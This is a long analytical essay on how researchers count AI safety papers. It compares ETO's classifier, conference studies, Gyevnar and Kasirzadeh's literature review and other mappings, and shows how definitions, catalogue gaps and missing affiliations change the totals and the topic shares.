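Corm was not impressed by most of the papers in the new database, which seemed to come from people "playing the university/academic game" who want citations and good jobs more than to prevent a catastrophe. If this is even roughly right, much of the database would fail Riedel and Deibel's test. A paper's citations show which literature the researchers know, but people can know the safety literature well without sharing the concerns behind it.

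### Asking what the paper is about

A content rule counts a paper as AI safety research if it fits a written definition of AI safety, usually judged from its title and abstract. This works even if the authors are unknown and cite nobody in the safety community. A language model can apply the definition to tens of thousands of papers, although the results depend heavily on what the definition includes.

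Roytburg and Miller used a broad definition of AI safety. They first searched for papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. In a test on hand-labelled papers, the safety keywords matched 91% of the safety papers but also 41% of unrelated ones, so they had a language model check every match. Its instructions defined safety as the technical challenge of making advanced AI systems robust, reliable, and likely to behave as intended. Ordinary cybersecurity didn't count. The 2020 study *AI safety* searched even more broadly, covering fairness, privacy and AI policy.

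Silva calls the definition of AI safety research a design choice and chose a narrow one, similar to the safety policies of the leading AI companies. It covers misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk in highly capable systems. General reliability work goes in a separate class. Work on adversarial robustness counts as safety when the model is a language model or an agent, and as reliability when it is a narrow vision system.

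The weakness of any content rule is that it admits work by people who weren't thinking about catastrophe. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* acknowledges that some of its safety papers may be only vaguely relevant to realistic dangers. It wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but language models were bad at this and even human judgements could conflict. It did look for links to a list of safety organisations and funders, and found them for only about 600 of roughly 2,300 safety papers. Researchers without such links may still care about catastrophe, and Steinhardt's complaint was that good researchers often have none. But it would be surprising if most of the other 1,700 papers came from the same worries that Riedel and Deibel started with.

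In the second pass, Silva added a check on motivation. The language model rated whether safety was a side note, an equal goal or the main goal of each paper, and Silva dropped the papers where it was a side note. This cut the safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182. A second model rated a sample and agreed with the first 85% of the time, but the two would often agree by chance because most papers pass the check. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Silva describes the motivation rating as the weakest label in the study. Even a perfect rating would only reflect what the abstract emphasises, which may not be why the authors began the work.

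Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh don't think that safety research has to start from existential risk. They think insisting on it shuts out people who approach safety from other directions, misleads the public about what the field does, and makes people who doubt the existential arguments resist safety measures in general. They found 2,666 papers by keyword search and 117 by following citations from 11 seed papers, then kept only those whose stated motivation included a clear need for safe AI, whether or not that need involved TAI. Their list of influential papers includes the one on common corruptions that Steinhardt had found missing.

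I have some sympathy with both positions. A donor who wants to know how many people are trying to prevent a catastrophe needs to ask about motivation, because counting by content will give too large a number. Someone who wants to know what defences exist should care much less about motivation, because a defence works equally well whatever its inventor was worried about.

### One paper, three rules

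Cohen's 2019 paper, one of the two on verification that Steinhardt wanted in the database, describes a technique called randomised smoothing. To classify a picture, you make many copies, add different random noise to each, run an ordinary classifier on all of them, and take the most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide enough margin, you can prove, to a chosen level of statistical confidence, that changing the picture by less than a certain amount would not alter the result.

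The paper probably fails on motivation. Many academics were already interested in adversarial examples, so someone would very likely have written it without any concern about TAI. Riedel added it to the database but expected it to be removed later. Steinhardt would include it under the version of the test that Riedel gave in the comments, which is whether the topic is likely to help with TAI safety.

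Corm's database starts in 2020, so a hypothetical 2021 follow-up that improves the guarantee would fall within its date range. The follow-up would cite a dozen or so earlier defences. If Claude's first search had found a reading list with a section on adversarial examples, three of those defences could easily be seeds, and Claude would then decide whether the follow-up was about safety. If the search had returned mostly papers on aligning language models, the same follow-up would never reach that stage.

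Rules based on a paper's content conflict. Roytburg and Miller's definition includes robustness, so a paper like Cohen's should count as safety research. Silva's definition would classify it as reliability research because the model is an image classifier, but would count the same mathematics as safety research if it were applied to a language model.

Papers like this are common enough to change the totals a great deal. Silva matched 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, and only 27% of those counted as safety under the narrower definition. Another 31% counted as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics.

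## How much AI research is about safety?

ETO put safety at about 2% of all AI research in its reports on 2017–2022 and 2018–2023, and its newest data imply about 3%. ETO aimed to define AI safety broadly enough to cover most of what people mean by the term, so these percentages include a large and mixed body of work.

### How ETO finds safety papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory counts research as AI safety if it helps AI systems do their job with minimal side effects. This includes work on alignment, monitoring, explainability, biased training data, resistance to noisy inputs, and user training. When developers haven't stated what a system is for, the Observatory's analysts assume the developers didn't intend anything a reasonable outsider would condemn. Under this assumption, a credit-scoring program that illegally discriminates by race is malfunctioning, so a paper on fixing it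 counts as safety research.

Under this definition, a paper on making a system follow utilitarian values would probably qualify, but one arguing that utilitarianism is the best ethical theory for AI developers probably would not. The definition excludes most research on privacy-preserving machine learning. It also excludes research agendas and studies of safety research, so ETO would not count most of the mappings themselves. Policy papers are less likely to qualify, and the analysts leave out anything whose relevance is unclear.

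The results reflect the broad definition. *The state of global AI safety research*, the Emerging Technology Observatory's report on 2017–2022, lists data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias among the prominent clusters of safety research. In the Observatory's newest company table, the German engineering firm Robert Bosch is among the ten companies with the most safety articles, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not.

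ETO and CSET's merged corpus has records of more than 280 million scholarly articles from five large catalogues, too many to check against this definition by hand. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety or not. Other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of them, and the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time. This is modest agreement for a yes-or-no question, and it limits how accurate any classifier tested against these labels can appear.

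The team then added 15,000 unmarked AI articles and assembled 83 labelling functions, which are small rules that vote on whether an article is about safety. The team wrote most of them, and software suggested some. Sixty-nine match words, patterns or dates in an article's title, abstract, venue or year. For instance, a rule might vote yes if an abstract contains "adversarial example". The other 14 vote based on which group of similarly worded articles a paper falls into. The team kept only rules with at least 74% precision on a set of articles reserved for developing them.

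The average article received about five votes from the rules, and the votes conflicted for roughly a tenth of the articles. Software combined the votes into a "weak" label for each article, and the team trained a classifier, a form of logistic regression, on these labels. Weak labels are less reliable than human ones, but producing thousands of them takes little effort. The classifier can also learn from wording that none of the rules include.

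Judged against the staff's labels on the validation set, about a quarter of the papers the classifier selected were not about safety (73.1% precision), and it missed about a fifth of the safety papers (79.8% recall). Its precision in the full corpus could well be lower, because safety papers are scarcer there. Some of the labelling functions used publication dates, which may have led the classifier to accept recent papers more readily. If so, ETO's growth figures are too high, but the validation scores can't show whether this happened.

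The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) runs the classifier only on AI articles with an English title or abstract. The corpus has no abstract in any language for 51% of its articles, so the classifier sometimes works from a title alone. Coverage of Chinese research is especially poor. Many Chinese journals are missing, though ETO had better access to them in the past. ETO cannot share the corpus because of licensing, but it publishes its safety labels for works in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, so outsiders can check how individual papers were labelled.

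### Three editions

The Emerging Technology Observatory has published counts for three overlapping six-year periods. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* covers 2018–2023, and its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* introduced the 2019–2024 data in 2026.

| | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety articles | about 30,000 | about 45,000 | about 56,000 (calculated) |
| Share of AI research | about 2% | about 2% | about 3% (calculated) |
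| Articles with US authors | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| Articles with Chinese authors | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Most-cited tenth: US authors | 58% | 44% | 30% |
| Most-cited tenth: Chinese authors | 20% | 18% | 16% |

The newest total, calculated from ETO's country tables, is between about 55,000 and 57,500 articles. The tables list 11,829 articles with US authors as 21% of the world total and 2,588 with German authors as 5%. Only a total in that range is consistent with both rounded percentages.

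The same method gives a total for AI research as a whole. The Emerging Technology Observatory counts 459,932 AI articles with Chinese authors for 2019–2024, or 25% of the total, and 261,681 with US authors, or 14%. The total must be between about 1.8 and 1.9 million articles, so safety's share is close to 3%.

The rise from 2% is smaller than it looks. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI research* counted about 1.2 million AI articles for 2017–2022, and the 30,000 safety articles are 2.5% of that. ETO presumably calculated the share from unrounded numbers and rounded it down to 2%.

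Pooling the six years also hides how quickly safety's share of AI research grew. Between 2017 and 2022, safety research grew by 315%, while AI research grew by 121%. If both grew steadily, safety's share rose from about 1.6% in 2017 to about 3% in 2022.

Growth may have slowed since then. Safety articles roughly quadrupled in each of the earlier periods (312% growth in 2018–2023). From 2019 to 2024, articles with US authors rose by 66%, those with British authors by 119%, and those with Chinese authors by 365%. Those with Indian authors rose by 1,481%, from a very small base. If each of the ten leading countries grew at a steady rate, their combined output rose by roughly 160%, about half the earlier pace. But country counts for 2024 are probably too low, because the catalogues are missing many authors' affiliations for that year. The missing data could explain part of the slowdown.

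Safety is still small compared with some other areas of AI research. ETO counts more than 130,000 articles on large language models for 2019–2024 and nearly 200,000 on AI in medicine. But safety has more than twice as many articles as autonomy, which has about 23,000 and covers self-driving technology and collaborative systems.

### Did American researchers lose half their share?

The reported US share of safety articles fell from 40% to 21% in two editions, over about two years, but this does not reflect a real change of that size.

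A paper with authors in several countries counts fully for each of them, so the shares don't have to add up to 100%. A paper whose authors have no known country counts toward the total but not toward any country, which lowers every country's share.

The fall in the share of articles with American authors, from 40% to 30%, is harder to explain. The 2017–2022 and 2018–2023 editions have five years in common. If ETO's data for those years had stayed the same, nearly all of the change would have to come from adding 2023. Suppose 2017 had about 2,000 of the original 30,000 articles. For the total to reach 45,000, 2023 would need about 17,000 articles, perhaps twice as many as 2022. Only about 14% of them could have American authors, compared with 40% in the earlier edition.

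Neither number is believable for a single year, so the data for earlier years must have changed too. Catalogues keep adding old papers, and ETO warns that its two most recent years may be materially incomplete. ETO also counts a paper as safety research only if a separate classifier labels it as AI research. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) mentions that CSET had updated that classifier, which may have changed which papers were included. ETO has not published enough information to separate these causes.

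A known change in the data may help explain the fall from 30% to 21%. In October 2025 the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) replaced its suppliers' affiliation data with the output of its own system for matching authors to organisations and countries. *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* says this added more than 3.5 million country affiliations, but that corrections lowered some publication counts. ETO also removed Web of Science, a commercial database, which reduced the number of publications in the corpus by about 7%, a loss it found to be fairly even across regions.

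The effect of the revision is visible in the US count. The 2018–2023 figures imply about 13,500 safety articles with US authors, but the 2019–2024 tables have only 11,829. The newer period drops 2018 and adds 2024, and US output was two-thirds higher in 2024 than in 2019, so the count should have risen by a thousand or more. Without the revision, the US share would have been about 26%. By this rough estimate, the revision accounts for about half of the fall from 30% to 21%.

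Google had the most safety articles in the 2018–2023 edition, but Carnegie Mellon leads the newer table with 646, followed by Tsinghua University with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. ETO does not group a company's divisions under their parent, so a new way of matching names can easily split a company's total or merge parts of it.

Thousands of the newest articles also seem to have no country information. The ten leading countries have 31,796 articles between them, even counting joint papers several times, which leaves at least 23,000 others. Japan, in tenth place, has 931, so no country outside the top ten can have more. Making up the difference would take at least 25 more countries publishing about as much as Japan, so missing country information is a much more likely explanation.

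The problem of missing affiliations may be getting worse. In *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, Jahn (2025) examined over 13 million journal articles from 25 publishers in OpenAlex, one of ETO's sources. In the November 2025 version, 84% of articles from 2023 listed an institution, but only 54% of those from 2025 did. The decline began with articles from 2024. Jahn thinks the main cause is that some publishers don't supply affiliations, and that technical faults at OpenAlex add to the problem. ETO can fill some of these gaps from its other sources, and Jahn looked only at journals, whereas much safety research appears at conferences or as preprints. Still, missing affiliations would reduce the measured US share even if American researchers were publishing as much as ever.

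Some of the decline is probably real. The 2017–2022 edition had 3.3 American safety articles for every Chinese one, and the newest has about 1.7. Missing affiliations wouldn't change this ratio if they affected both countries equally. American authors' share of all AI articles also fell, from 18% to 14%, though by much less than their share of safety articles.

Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported ETO figures showing that safety made up 5% of American AI research and 1% of Chinese AI research in 2017–2021. The newest tables give about 4.5% and 1.5%. American AI researchers therefore seem to put about the same share of their effort into safety as before, while researchers in China put in a somewhat larger share than before, though still a smaller one than American researchers. The 21% is best read as a minimum, since some of the papers without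 a country must have American authors.

### Older and narrower counts

Before ETO's reports, researchers had measured parts of the field but not its total size. For the 2020 study *AI safety*, Mislav Juric and colleagues at the University of Zagreb wrote a separate search query for each of about a dozen topics. They refined the queries in Scopus, a database of mostly peer-reviewed publications, then ran them in Web of Science and Google Scholar. Their query for adversarial robustness was "adversarial examples". They dropped verifiability because they couldn't find a query that returned mostly relevant papers.

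Juric and colleagues looked at papers from 1985 to 2019 and found that AI safety research increased significantly from 2015. Interpretability and explainable AI contributed most to the growth. There was still little work on reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, or on interruptibility, meaning whether people can safely stop a system. Juric and colleagues thought that secrecy such as MIRI's might explain some of these gaps.

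The keyword counts suggest that much of this literature had little to do with advanced AI. "Fuzzy systems" appears 929 times and "genetic algorithms" 738 times. The journal with the most technical safety papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*. The queries for interpretability would catch any paper that presents its model's interpretability as an advantage, including much ordinary applied work.

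CSET's brief covers robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns what its objective should be when people find it hard to write one down. CSET's analysts had already grouped the scientific literature into clusters of papers linked by citations, and they looked for clusters related to each area. A cluster can include relevant papers that a keyword search would miss because they use unfamiliar terms. But clusters don't match topics neatly, as Aiken and colleagues point out, and the three areas were not meant to cover all of AI safety. The brief is therefore more useful for seeing how particular lines of research grew, and in which countries, than for estimating the size of the field.

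The smallest recent count comes from *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025), which searched titles, abstracts and keywords in Scopus for "AI safety" or "safe AI". It analysed 608 publications from 1995 to June 2025, 82% of which had appeared since the start of 2021. The yearly number rose from 86 in 2023 to 198 in 2024, and 2025 already had 120 by the time of the search in June. American authors contributed to 37% of the papers, British authors to 19% and Chinese authors to 8%.

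For 2019–2024, Azmi and colleagues have 445 publications, and ETO has more than a hundred times as many. Scopus has far fewer preprints, but this can't explain most of the difference. The search finds researchers who describe their work as "AI safety". Those who prove that an image classifier resists small changes to a picture, or who correct a biased hiring model, often have no reason to use the term. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who has long warned about uncontrollable AI, wrote 25 of the 608 papers, which ties Louisville with Oxford at the top of the list of institutions.

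### Why conferences show a higher share

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* reports that safety papers made up 8.3% of the papers accepted in 2026 at the three machine learning conferences it covers, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. This is compatible with ETO's figure of 2% or 3%, because the two figures count different sets of safety papers and divide by different totals.

ETO's denominator is very large because it includes AI articles from every discipline. To identify them, ETO's data team trained models on the subject tags that authors and editors assign to arXiv papers, then ran the models on English-language articles from all fields. About a tenth of the AI articles from 2019–2024 apply AI to medicine. If a hospital team uses a standard neural network to find tumours in scans and publishes the result in a radiology journal, the paper increases ETO's denominator and slightly lowers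 its safety share. It doesn't affect the conference figure, because it wasn't presented at one of the conferences.

ETO's definition of safety research is wider than the conference study's, which by itself would raise ETO's share. ETO would probably count a paper on reducing false statements by chatbots as safety research, but the conference study had a separate class for truthfulness. ETO would also count plenty of work on fairness and human-computer interaction. The conferences still have a higher share, mainly because they leave out most of the applied research in ETO's denominator.

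The figures also cover different periods. The conference figure is for 2026 alone, while ETO's newest figure pools six years ending in 2024, including some when safety was a much smaller part of the field.

If 27% of ETO's 56,000 articles met Silva's stricter definition, the same share as in Roytburg and Miller's collection, about 15,000 would remain, and safety's share of AI research would fall from 3% to less than 1%. The two collections differ, so the share that qualifies may not be the same.

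## Which safety problems receive the most published papers?

Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019 are about interpretability, alignment training, adversarial robustness or red-teaming. Of the 2,328 papers, 34 are mainly about scheming and deception, and 3 are mainly about biological risks. These counts come from the study in which safety papers made up 8.3% of the papers those conferences accepted in 2026. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched a wider academic literature and found a very different mix, in which noisy data and outliers were the most common topic.

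### Sorting 55,794 papers

The conference study's team collected every main-conference paper from ICLR and ICML for 2019–2026 and from NeurIPS for 2019–2025, 55,794 in total. They had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and put the paper in one of four classes:

- AI safety, meaning misalignment and the safety of frontier models
- truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI
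- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains and scored it on a seven-point rubric for how centrally it deals with safety.

The second class affects the topic counts. Much explainable AI research tries to justify the decisions of ordinary models, for instance by highlighting the parts of a scan that led a classifier to report a tumour. Such papers probably went into the second class, so the study's interpretability total leaves them out. The team say the line between safety and its neighbouring classes is fuzzy. They published their full instructions to the model and its reasoning for every safety paper, so readers can look up any label they doubt.

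The collection of papers looks sound. Silva separately gathered the main-track papers from the same three conferences for 2020–2025 and got identical totals for 2020, 2022 and 2023. Over all six years, the two collections differ by less than 1%. Any disagreement between the two studies about how much of this work is safety research therefore almost certainly comes from how they classified the papers.

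| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers grew more than a hundredfold, partly because the conferences grew. They accepted over four times as many papers in 2026 as in 2019, even without NeurIPS. If safety had kept its 2019 share of accepted papers, there would have been about 40 safety papers in 2026. Acceptance rates stayed between 20% and 30%, so the conferences didn't become much easier to get into.

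Safety's share grew the most in 2024, when it almost tripled. Researchers wrote most of that year's papers in the eighteen months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The release probably explains much of the increase, because it gave many more people a capable chatbot to study, attack and repair.

The count excludes NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. This probably has little effect on the 8.3%, because the three conferences have similar shares of safety papers, but it greatly reduces the total number of safety papers. NeurIPS accepted 5,286 papers in 2025 by Silva's count. If it accepts as many in 2026 and 8.3% of them are about safety, the year's total will be about 1,440.

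### The 17 subdomains

The descriptions below give the usual meaning of each term.

| Subdomain | Usual meaning | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | working out what happens inside a model | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | training a model to behave as intended | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | resisting inputs designed to cause failures | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming | attacking a model to find its flaws | 286 | 12.3% |
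| Safeguards | filters, refusals and similar protections | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | supervising AI on work that people struggle to check | 164 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | testing for abilities such as hacking | 55 | 2.4% |
| Monitoring | watching what a model does in use | 53 | 2.3% |
| Multi-agent safety | preventing harm from AI systems interacting | 45 | 1.9% |
| Scheming and deception | studying models that covertly pursue other aims | 34 | 1.5% |
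| Agent foundations | mathematics of goal-directed agents | 27 | 1.2% |
| Policy and governance | rules and institutions for AI | 26 | 1.1% |
| Control | limiting the damage an untrusted model can do | 9 | 0.4% |
| Strategy and forecasting | predicting AI progress and planning for it | 8 | 0.3% |
| Model organisms | giving a model a flaw on purpose, to study it | 5 | 0.2% |
| Biorisk | dangers such as engineered viruses | 3 | 0.1% |
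| AI welfare | whether AI systems can be harmed | 2 | 0.1% |

The four largest subdomains contain 73% of the papers. Adding safeguards and scalable oversight brings the total to almost 89%, which leaves 267 papers for the other eleven subdomains.

The smallest counts are easy to misread. One research group could double the conference literature on control in a productive year. Each paper has only one label, and the 3 under biorisk are certainly not the only ones relevant to biological weapons. Some of the 55 papers on dangerous capabilities probably test whether models can answer virology questions, and some of the 199 on safeguards probably describe ways to stop models from giving those answers.

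Multi-agent safety has a similar problem, since a method for monitoring one agent could also help with a group of them. Still, other evidence suggests that few papers address the dangers specific to groups. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined 163 papers that engage substantially with both AI safety and AI ethics, or at least combine the two fields' concerns. The rarest of 15 themes, found in only six papers, was that individually safe systems can be unsafe together, for instance because they collude or all fail in the same way.

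The venues also affect the ranking. Machine learning conference reviewers like new techniques with measurable results, which suits interpretability and alignment training. Arguments about international treaties and forecasts of AI progress usually appear elsewhere. The team therefore recommend treating their numbers as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research, rather than as a picture of the whole field, much of which appears in preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts. The clearest cases are control and model organisms, where a good deal of safety organisations' work never reaches these conferences.

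### From robustness to interpretability

The table pools eight years of papers, but 91% are from 2024 or later, so it mostly describes recent work. Adversarial robustness was the largest subdomain from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Monitoring, dangerous-capability evaluations, and scheming and deception grew from almost no papers.

The three conferences accepted only 105 safety papers in total from 2020 to 2022, so a handful of groups working on adversarial examples could have put robustness first in the early ranking.

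Researchers kept working on adversarial robustness after it lost the lead, and in greater numbers than before, but interpretability grew faster. At least 184 of the 298 robustness papers came out in 2023 or later, since there were only 114 safety papers of any kind before then.

Some of the new subdomains, such as testing models for knowledge of virology or for concealed aims, became practical to study only once models could write, plan and use tools. Their counts are low partly because they had only two or three years to accumulate papers, while robustness had eight. The pooled percentages therefore understate their current share, though the size of the gap can't be calculated from the totals.

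### Who is writing the new papers?

Most of the growth has come from researchers with no visible connection to the organisations and funders that specialise in AI safety. The conference study measured this by searching each paper's first page and acknowledgments for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then classified each match as an affiliation, a thank-you or a passing mention.

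In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a connection. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the team could retrieve had one. The number with a connection therefore rose by 145, while the number without one rose by 800. The team estimate that they missed about a tenth of affiliations, and they had no text for 45 ICML 2026 papers whose titles had changed. Correcting for the missed affiliations and assuming that all 45 papers had a connection would raise the 2026 share from 16% to only about 21%.

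The team describe the specialists' share as slightly shrinking, but their totals suggest a steeper fall. About 600 papers across all years have a connection, including 150 from 2026. That leaves roughly 450 of about 1,330 earlier papers, or a third, compared with less than a sixth in 2026. A fixed list of organisations will miss newer ones, which could explain part of the drop.

The list of leading organisations depends on how the team assigned credit. Counting each paper once, under the organisation that apparently led it, puts the training programme MATS first with 48 papers. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, has 46, and Google DeepMind has 42. MATS got credit even if a paper mentioned it only in the acknowledgments, whereas companies got credit only if their own staff led the paper. Counting every affiliation gives Google DeepMind 107 papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51.

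Funding is much more concentrated. Researchers thanked Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, in 120 papers, about a fifth of all those with a connection. They thanked the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, in 10.

If outsiders write five-sixths of the papers, their interests largely determine which subdomains look big. A professor who already studies robustness can move from image classifiers to chatbots without changing much else, and the resulting papers will count as safety research. Moving to agent foundations or the control of scheming models would mean learning a new literature. The team concludes that further effort should go into making existing researchers' work better, more relevant and more varied, because more papers are no longer the main need.

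Companies and universities also concentrate on different problems. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. It used keywords and a language model to select 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and the language model to give each paper one of eight labels. It divided credit for each paper among institutions according to their share of its authors. Company research was increasingly about alignment and testing models before release, while work on bias came mainly from universities. Of all the generative AI papers, not just those on safety, only 4% of the companies' and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes uses or risks of released products, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These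 percentages depend on a separate keyword search, which included "addictive" and "persuasion" but would miss a paper on people's emotional dependence on chatbots unless it used one of the listed words.

### What a search for "robust" finds

For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus, which cover other disciplines as well as computer science. A paper's title, abstract or keywords had to include a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with some stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning. The last requirement can't have excluded many papers, because it accepted words such as "model", "system", "data" and "train", and almost every machine learning abstract has one of those.

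The search produced 2,666 papers, which is surprisingly few. The Emerging Technology Observatory counted about 1.2 million AI articles for 2017–2022 alone, though from a bigger set of catalogues. If even one in a hundred of those contained "robust" or another safety word, that would be about 12,000 articles. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh presumably narrowed the results further, so someone who ran the same query today would probably get a very different set of papers.

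After adding the 117 papers from citations, they screened everything by title and abstract, then read what remained in full. They checked each paper's motivation and rejected papers that weren't mainly about AI or that applied only to one narrow use. This left 383 papers, or 14%. They read these closely, added their own keywords, and grouped the risks into eight types, building on a scheme from DeepMind.

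| Risk type, most common first | What the papers work on |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | wrong labels, corrupted inputs, unusual data points |
| Lack of monitoring | opaque models, explanations, privacy violations |
| System misspecification | wrong requirements, poor modelling choices, slow retraining |
| Lack of control enforcement | goals that don't match people's preferences |
| Unsafe exploration | agents that break constraints while learning by trial and error |
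| Adversarial attacks | inputs designed to mislead, poisoned training data |
| Non-stationary distributions | conditions that change after training |
| Undesirable behaviour | agents that modify themselves or resist correction, superintelligence |

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh gave the label "noise and outliers" to 110 of 383 papers (about 29%) and "undesirable behaviour" to 20 (about 5%). Some papers have more than one label, and their chart shows 23.2% and 4.2% because it divides by the total of 475 labels.

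The ranking is hard to compare with the conference study's because the categories differ. Lack of monitoring, which includes much of interpretability, came second, so both studies found a lot of work on understanding opaque models. But adversarial attacks came sixth of eight in this ranking, although adversarial robustness came third of 17 in the conference study.

### The case for a broad conception of safety

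Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh wanted to test the common idea that AI safety means preventing human extinction, and their review later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) summarises the review for policymakers and gives the same cut-off date and total of 383 papers. Only a very small fraction of those papers dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical ways to reduce a risk.

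Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that the rest of this work continues a long tradition of making technology safe. Engineers have long wanted machines to keep working in bad conditions, and a classifier that copes with corrupted data meets the same need. Keeping a learning agent within set limits is a problem in control theory. Defending a model against malicious inputs resembles cybersecurity, and the methods for proving an AI system safe come from the verification of ordinary software and hardware. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a branch of technological safety, and that people who doubt the extinction scenarios belong in it as much as anyone else. They don't want research on existential risk to stop.

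In the policy article, Kasirzadeh describes what this would mean in practice. Legislators could require tests for failures that people can observe today, without first agreeing about superintelligence. Governments could set up a confidential database of AI near misses, like the one in aviation. Software security experts and safety engineers would see a place for themselves in the field.

Kasirzadeh also considers two objections. The first is that fixes for present systems won't work on a superintelligent one. Kasirzadeh replies that safety engineering has always advanced step by step, as when early aircraft inspections developed into today's strict rules over decades of accidents. This is a weak reply to someone who worries about extinction, because aviation learned from crashes that left the rest of the world intact. The second objection is that talk of extinction attracts money and attention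 to important problems. Kasirzadeh grants that focus has some value, but thinks it does harm when it crowds out other research or damages public trust. That reply is stronger, though it depends on how much crowding out there is, which can't be determined from the 383 papers.

### Can the evidence support it?

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh may have found so much work on robustness because they searched for the word "robust". Statisticians have long used it for methods that tolerate bad data, whether or not safety is at stake. The papers they cite under noise and outliers include one on classifying data when some of the labels are wrong, and one on a prediction technique, published in the *Journal of Process Control*. "Safe" has technical meanings too. They cite research on "safe semi-supervised learning", where the word usually means that adding unlabelled examples won't make a classifier less accurate.

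Their screening should have removed the worst of these, since a paper had to present safe AI as part of its motivation. They seem to have applied this test generously, though, because the papers on mislabelled data and process control got through. But they also rejected papers about a single narrow use, which probably excluded a lot of conventional safety engineering that would have helped their case, such as work on one type of medical device or vehicle.

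The central claim holds even without the most doubtful category, the 110 papers on noise and outliers. At least 273 papers remain, and no more than 20 of them are in the category that includes existential risk. The conference study supports the same conclusion. It defines safety in terms of misalignment and frontier models, and its team didn't select papers by keyword, yet most of the papers they identified are about finding or fixing problems in existing models. Most academics in the field publish on topics other than preventing extinction.

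The proportions are much less reliable, because different search words or sources would have changed them. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out forum posts and nearly all preprints, where people worried about extinction often publish, and they acknowledge that this excludes a significant part of the field. The 20 papers on undesirable behaviour also don't show how much research bears on existential risk. Mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a system with goals of its own, is a standard worry about advanced AI, but it appears in a different category, lack of control enforcement. Papers that don't mention catastrophe can also help to prevent one.

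Even exact figures for each topic's share of papers wouldn't settle what the field ought to include. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), there is no consensus on what does or should make a topic part of AI safety, and where people draw the boundaries has consequences for a discipline. A survey of existing papers can correct a mistaken description of the field. But someone who thinks the field should concentrate on extinction risk could accept every number in the review and still believe that most AI safety researchers are working on the wrong problems.

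### After November 2023

The review is also out of date, because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh ran their last search on 1 November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Of the safety papers published at the three machine learning conferences since 2019, 91% appeared after 2023. Much of the older literature is about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, or about standard classifiers such as random forests. The ranking of the eight risks best describes academic safety research before language models became its main subject.

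For their 2026 study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh extended the collection to 1,780 safety papers, up to July 2025. They added papers and preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, which reduces the original bias towards peer-reviewed work. The larger collection covers several problems missing from the eight headings, including collusion between AI systems, agents that repeatedly improve themselves, and language models whose written reasoning doesn't reflect how they reached an answer.

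Noisy data is still a common subject, but probably less dominant than before. About 414 papers in the combined safety and ethics collections have the label "noise and outliers", not counting the few that engage substantially with both fields. Even if all 414 were safety papers, they would make up 23% of the 1,780, compared with 29% of the original 383. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the newer labels come from titles and abstracts alone. One of the two researchers assigned all the newer labels, and nobody has compared them with labels from an independent reader.

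## Which catastrophe scenarios does the safety community's own work address?

Arb Research's 2025 review covers many of the preprints and forum posts that conference counts leave out. Unlike most mappings, it also links research agendas to the dangers they might reduce. It most often links them to goals that go wrong outside training, AIs that deceive their supervisors, and the difficulty of specifying human values. Only three agendas are linked to the danger that a rival deploys an unsafe system first. The review has no separate category for scenarios in which people lose control gradually or through the interaction of many AI systems.

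### What the 74 agendas produced

The spreadsheet version of the Shallow Review gives the number of outputs for each agenda. The totals below sum these by branch, excluding the 53 outputs listed under individual companies.

| Branch | What its researchers do | Agendas | Outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
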